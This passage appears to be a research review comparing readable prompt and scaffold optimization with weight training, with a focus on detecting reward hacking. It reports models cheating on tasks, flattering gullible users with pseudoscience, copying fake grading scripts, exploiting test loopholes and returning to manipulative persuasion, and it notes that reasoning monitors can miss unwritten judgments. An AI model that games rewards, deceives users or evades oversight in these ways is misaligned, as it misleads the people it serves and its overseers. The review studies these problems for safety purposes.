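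Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can cheat without planning to, which favours the prompts in this comparison. Cheating at programming usually takes planning, and the planning tends to appear in the model's reasoning, as when GPT-OSS wrote "let's cheat". Still, a person has to read only one prompt per run, whereas a trained model writes new reasoning for every task, and the task on which its reasoning would reveal the cheating may not have come up yet.

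Someone who finds a bad instruction can also delete it. When the researchers had a language model remove the descriptions of cheating from the prompts, the cheating rate and the faulty reward generally fell, and performance on the intended goal rose. In the sycophancy example, the remaining lines are instructions to cite psychology and neuroscience and to suggest therapy.

In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Because the rewards were deliberately faulty, part of that lead may reflect more thorough cheating rather than greater ability. The researchers narrowed the gap by showing GEPA sample answers from the trained model, which helped even when they left out the model's reasoning. The resulting prompt can describe some of the trained model's strategies.

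A developer could also run GEPA before any training, see which of the evaluator's flaws the resulting prompt exploits, and fix them. This would complement Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, which covers only flaws that someone has already listed.

Some optimized prompts are harder to read. *PREFPO*, a paper about a prompt optimizer of that name, reports that existing methods produce prompts 14.7 times their original length or with 34% repeated content. PrefPO reduces these problems by a factor of three to five. Biddulph and Carroll use their own tool to remove instructions that don't add to the reward, and the shortened sycophancy prompt still contains the rule for sorting users.

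They expect similar benefits from optimizing whole scaffolds, but tested only prompts. The workflow that Shao and colleagues evolved was also readable, yet it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.

### What a readable prompt leaves out

In a few cases, the language model deleted the main description of the cheat from the instructions but left phrases that still caused some cheating. In Hinted MMLU, for example, some hints were fake Python scripts that seemed to grade the answer. A system prompt calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

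Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such phrases. That is plausible if the person knows which cheat to look for, as Biddulph and Carroll did. Someone who didn't know about the false hints might think the line about the grading script was harmless role-play.

A prompt may also not reveal a bad habit that the model already had. An early version of Word Chain told the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to leave it out. The researchers solved this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

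An optimized prompt shows only what the loop added to the model's behaviour. In a system built around a frozen frontier model, most of the system's behaviour comes from the model's earlier training, so reading every edit the loop made would still leave most of it unexplained.

Wahi therefore distinguishes between reviewing an edit and reviewing the outputs it leads to. A reviewer can tell from the edit whether the text looks reasonable, but needs the outputs to tell whether the behaviour changed as intended. In the review system Wahi describes, automatic checks can reject an edit that a reviewing model approved, and tests after the edit can reveal damage the reviewer missed. Limiting the edits per round isn't enough either, since many small edits can add up to a large change.

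### What can be read from a weight change

The safety advantage of readable edits also depends on how hard weights are to read. Researchers have developed several methods, called model diffing, for comparing a model before and after training.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the scores a model gives to every possible next token before and after training. The tokens whose scores rose can reveal the purpose of the training, even in text on an unrelated subject. If a loop has trained a refund agent to hand out vouchers, for example, the word "voucher" might become slightly more likely in a text about gardening, though still too unlikely to appear in an answer.

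Other methods compare the numbers that the two models compute internally. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared list of directions in those numbers, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept, and shows which directions changed. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted crosscoders to narrow training, which earlier versions handled badly. They tested the method on ten models with known quirks, such as false beliefs or emergent misalignment. It reliably found directions that caused the trained behaviour, and the researchers could use those directions to reduce it. But the models had only 1 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers already knew that each one had a quirk to find.

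Crosscoders can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences between two models come from how the crosscoder itself learns.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, had models describe their own changes in plain language. They trained an adapter on weight changes they had created with known effects. When they attached the adapter to another fine-tuned model, the model described how fine-tuning had changed it. They showed that this works in two settings, reporting a hidden behaviour and summarizing new knowledge. Such a description can be as readable as a prompt, but unlike a prompt it is not the change itself, so it can be wrong about what the weights do.

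Finding out how a weight change altered a model's behaviour may not require looking inside the model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe how two models' behaviour differed, and it did about as well as a method that analyses their internal features. The same comparison should work on an agent before and after a prompt edit, so it helps with changes to scaffolds as well as weights.

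None of these methods makes a weight change as easy to inspect as a line of text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and that partial understanding can create false confidence when these methods are used for safety.

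Monitoring a model's written reasoning is another popular way to catch reward hacking, but Biddulph and Carroll point out several weaknesses. Some models don't reason in writing, and the written reasoning of others may drift into nonsense. A model can also make a quick judgement, such as whether a user is gullible, without writing it down. Even when the reasoning reveals a cheat, developers can't fix it by deleting a line of text.

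Removing a habit from the weights takes more training. *IR³* (2026) proposes estimating the reward a model has learned to pursue, splitting that estimate into a legitimate part and a cheating part, and then fine-tuning the model again. One version rewards only the legitimate part, and another subtracts the cheating part. A third raises the penalty when estimated cheating exceeds a set limit and relaxes it afterwards. All three depend on splitting the reward correctly.

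Sometimes the text and the weights have to be examined together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models learned to exploit a loophole in arithmetic tasks. During training, the prompt included the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." The models cheated almost every time when the prompt contained that sentence and almost never when it was removed. A test without the sentence would have missed the problem, and a later prompt edit with similar wording could bring the cheating back.

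### Whether the gain stays in the scaffold

In the comments on Christiano's post, the user habryka predicted that gains would not stay in readable scaffolds. The user argued that training already rewarded short answers, which encouraged models to plan internally. Developers would then train whole agents by reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments, and the results would be hard to audit. The user also expected scaffolding to matter less, and noted that Auto-GPT, a popular scaffold at the time, did not work.

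Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample. This agent plays Minecraft fairly well, and experiments that removed parts of its scaffold showed that those parts mattered. Christiano expected written reasoning and tool use to give models a growing advantage over immediate answers. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, and that trained models would still break tasks into pieces people understand.

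Later results support parts of both predictions. Changing the scaffold moved a frozen model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points, so scaffolds matter more than habryka expected. But training has also produced substantial gains. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, for example, reinforcement learning improved predictions of a program's output more than twice as much as an optimized prompt did.

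Developers can also use a scaffold to produce a gain and then train the model until it no longer needs the scaffold. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harness-Zero* for three kinds of task: spreadsheet work, operating simulated apps, and working out which starting materials would produce a given chemical.

For each field, a loop evolved a specialized scaffold by analysing failures on training tasks. The researchers then turned that scaffold into private guidance for a reviewing agent. For example, code that blocked risky actions became a warning to the reviewer whenever the model proposed such an action.

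The model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked in a plain scaffold with a single tool for running commands. Before any of its responses took effect, the reviewer either accepted it or replaced it with the smallest correction that followed the guidance. Let cₜ be everything the model had seen by turn t, and ỹₜ the response that finally took effect. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize

−Σ log π_θ(ỹₜ | cₜ)

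where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to a response, and the sum runs over all turns of the recorded attempts. This makes the accepted responses more probable, including those that the reviewer wrote. Afterwards, Ye and colleagues removed the reviewer and its guidance.

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original model, plain scaffold | 23.3% |
| Original model, specialized scaffold | 41.7% |
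| Trained model, plain scaffold | 44.3% |

The trained model also used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task, which gives companies a financial reason to move gains into the weights. In a separate comparison, training with guided review led to a score of 30%, compared with 3–15% for other sources of training data, including a stronger model's own attempts, so much of the gain seems to have come from the guidance.

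During this process, people can read the scaffold, the guidance and every correction, but they deploy a set of weights. Ye and colleagues examined 28 behaviours that the specialized scaffold had brought out and the original model lacked, and the trained model recovered 82.3% of them on average. The scaffold is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to what the model learned. It also doesn't explain why the trained model did 2.6 points better than the original model did with the specialized scaffold.

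Christiano had recommended something similar. In a reply that is evidently his, he says the obvious approach is to improve performance with written reasoning and decomposition and "then to distill the result back into the model". He favours rewarding an action by an overseer's opinion of it rather than by its consequences, and considers this roughly as safe as training by imitation.

Harness-Zero partly fits this recommendation, since the reviewer judges each response without seeing hidden solutions or the evaluator's feedback. But the guidance came from a loop that analyzed failures on scored tasks, so a flaw in the scoring could enter the guidance and then the weights. Deleting the guidance would not remove the flaw from the weights.

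*AgentArk* (2026) describes a similar transfer from a group of agents to a single model. The aim is for the model to learn from the agents' debates how to generate, criticize and refine an answer internally. If this succeeds, the system no longer needs a debate that people could read.

Developers may still have reasons to keep gains outside the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes methods in which a stronger model writes tools for a weaker one without changing the weaker model's weights. According to the survey, the direction of transfer affects what survives a model update. A company that often changes models may prefer a library of tools to gains that it would have to train into each new model.

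Many systems, such as SIA, train the model and evolve its scaffold together, so the result may depend on both. Ye and colleagues cite a controlled study of coding agents in which changing the test scaffold affected performance more than changing the training method did. Training with feedback from several scaffolds did not improve the model's performance in a minimal scaffold it hadn't trained with.

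Training can make an instruction ineffective even when it stays in the prompt. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that learn to persuade through reinforcement learning, rewarded only for the outcome. Before training, adding definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies to the prompt reduced unacceptable strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. As training continued, the models quickly went back to the unacceptable strategies, but the definitions in the prompt stayed the same, so reading it would not have revealed the change.

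### Safety tests that go out of date

Relying on scaffolds also makes it harder to know what a model can do. Suppose a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities in a simple scaffold and finds none. If someone later builds a better scaffold, that result may no longer hold, even though the model hasn't changed.

Ye and colleagues measured how much a specialized scaffold changed the scores of two frozen models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the plain scaffold and with the specialized one.

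| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 31.0 → 56.0 | 50.0 → 66.0 |
| Simulated apps | 75.0 → 91.1 | 96.4 → 94.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 76.0 → 77.0 | 83.0 → 84.0 |

A test with the plain scaffold would have underestimated DeepSeek-V4-Pro's performance on the chemistry task by 25 points, but it would have been almost right on spreadsheets. Testers therefore can't account for better scaffolds by adding a standard allowance.

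Christiano thinks underestimates are one of the easiest ways for precautions to fail, even at a careful company. He also warns of an "overhang", in which companies spend billions on models but little on scaffolds, so a small later investment suddenly makes existing models much more capable. Improving scaffolds early would use up some of those easy gains before AI becomes more dangerous.

He offers rough numbers for this trade. If better scaffolds speed up AI progress by one day now, he guesses that progress will be half a day slower later, and that an extra day for safety work will be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. The benefit is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 day in today's terms, which cancels the cost. He considers a later slowdown of 0 to 0.9 days plausible, which would put the benefit between 0 and 1.8 days. One commenter objected that experience with today's agents will also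 help people build more powerful ones when better models arrive, which would reduce the benefit.

Training also makes old test results obsolete, but it produces a new model, so the developer has an obvious time to test again. A customer can improve a scaffold without telling the company that built the model, and that company may never learn that its tests are out of date.
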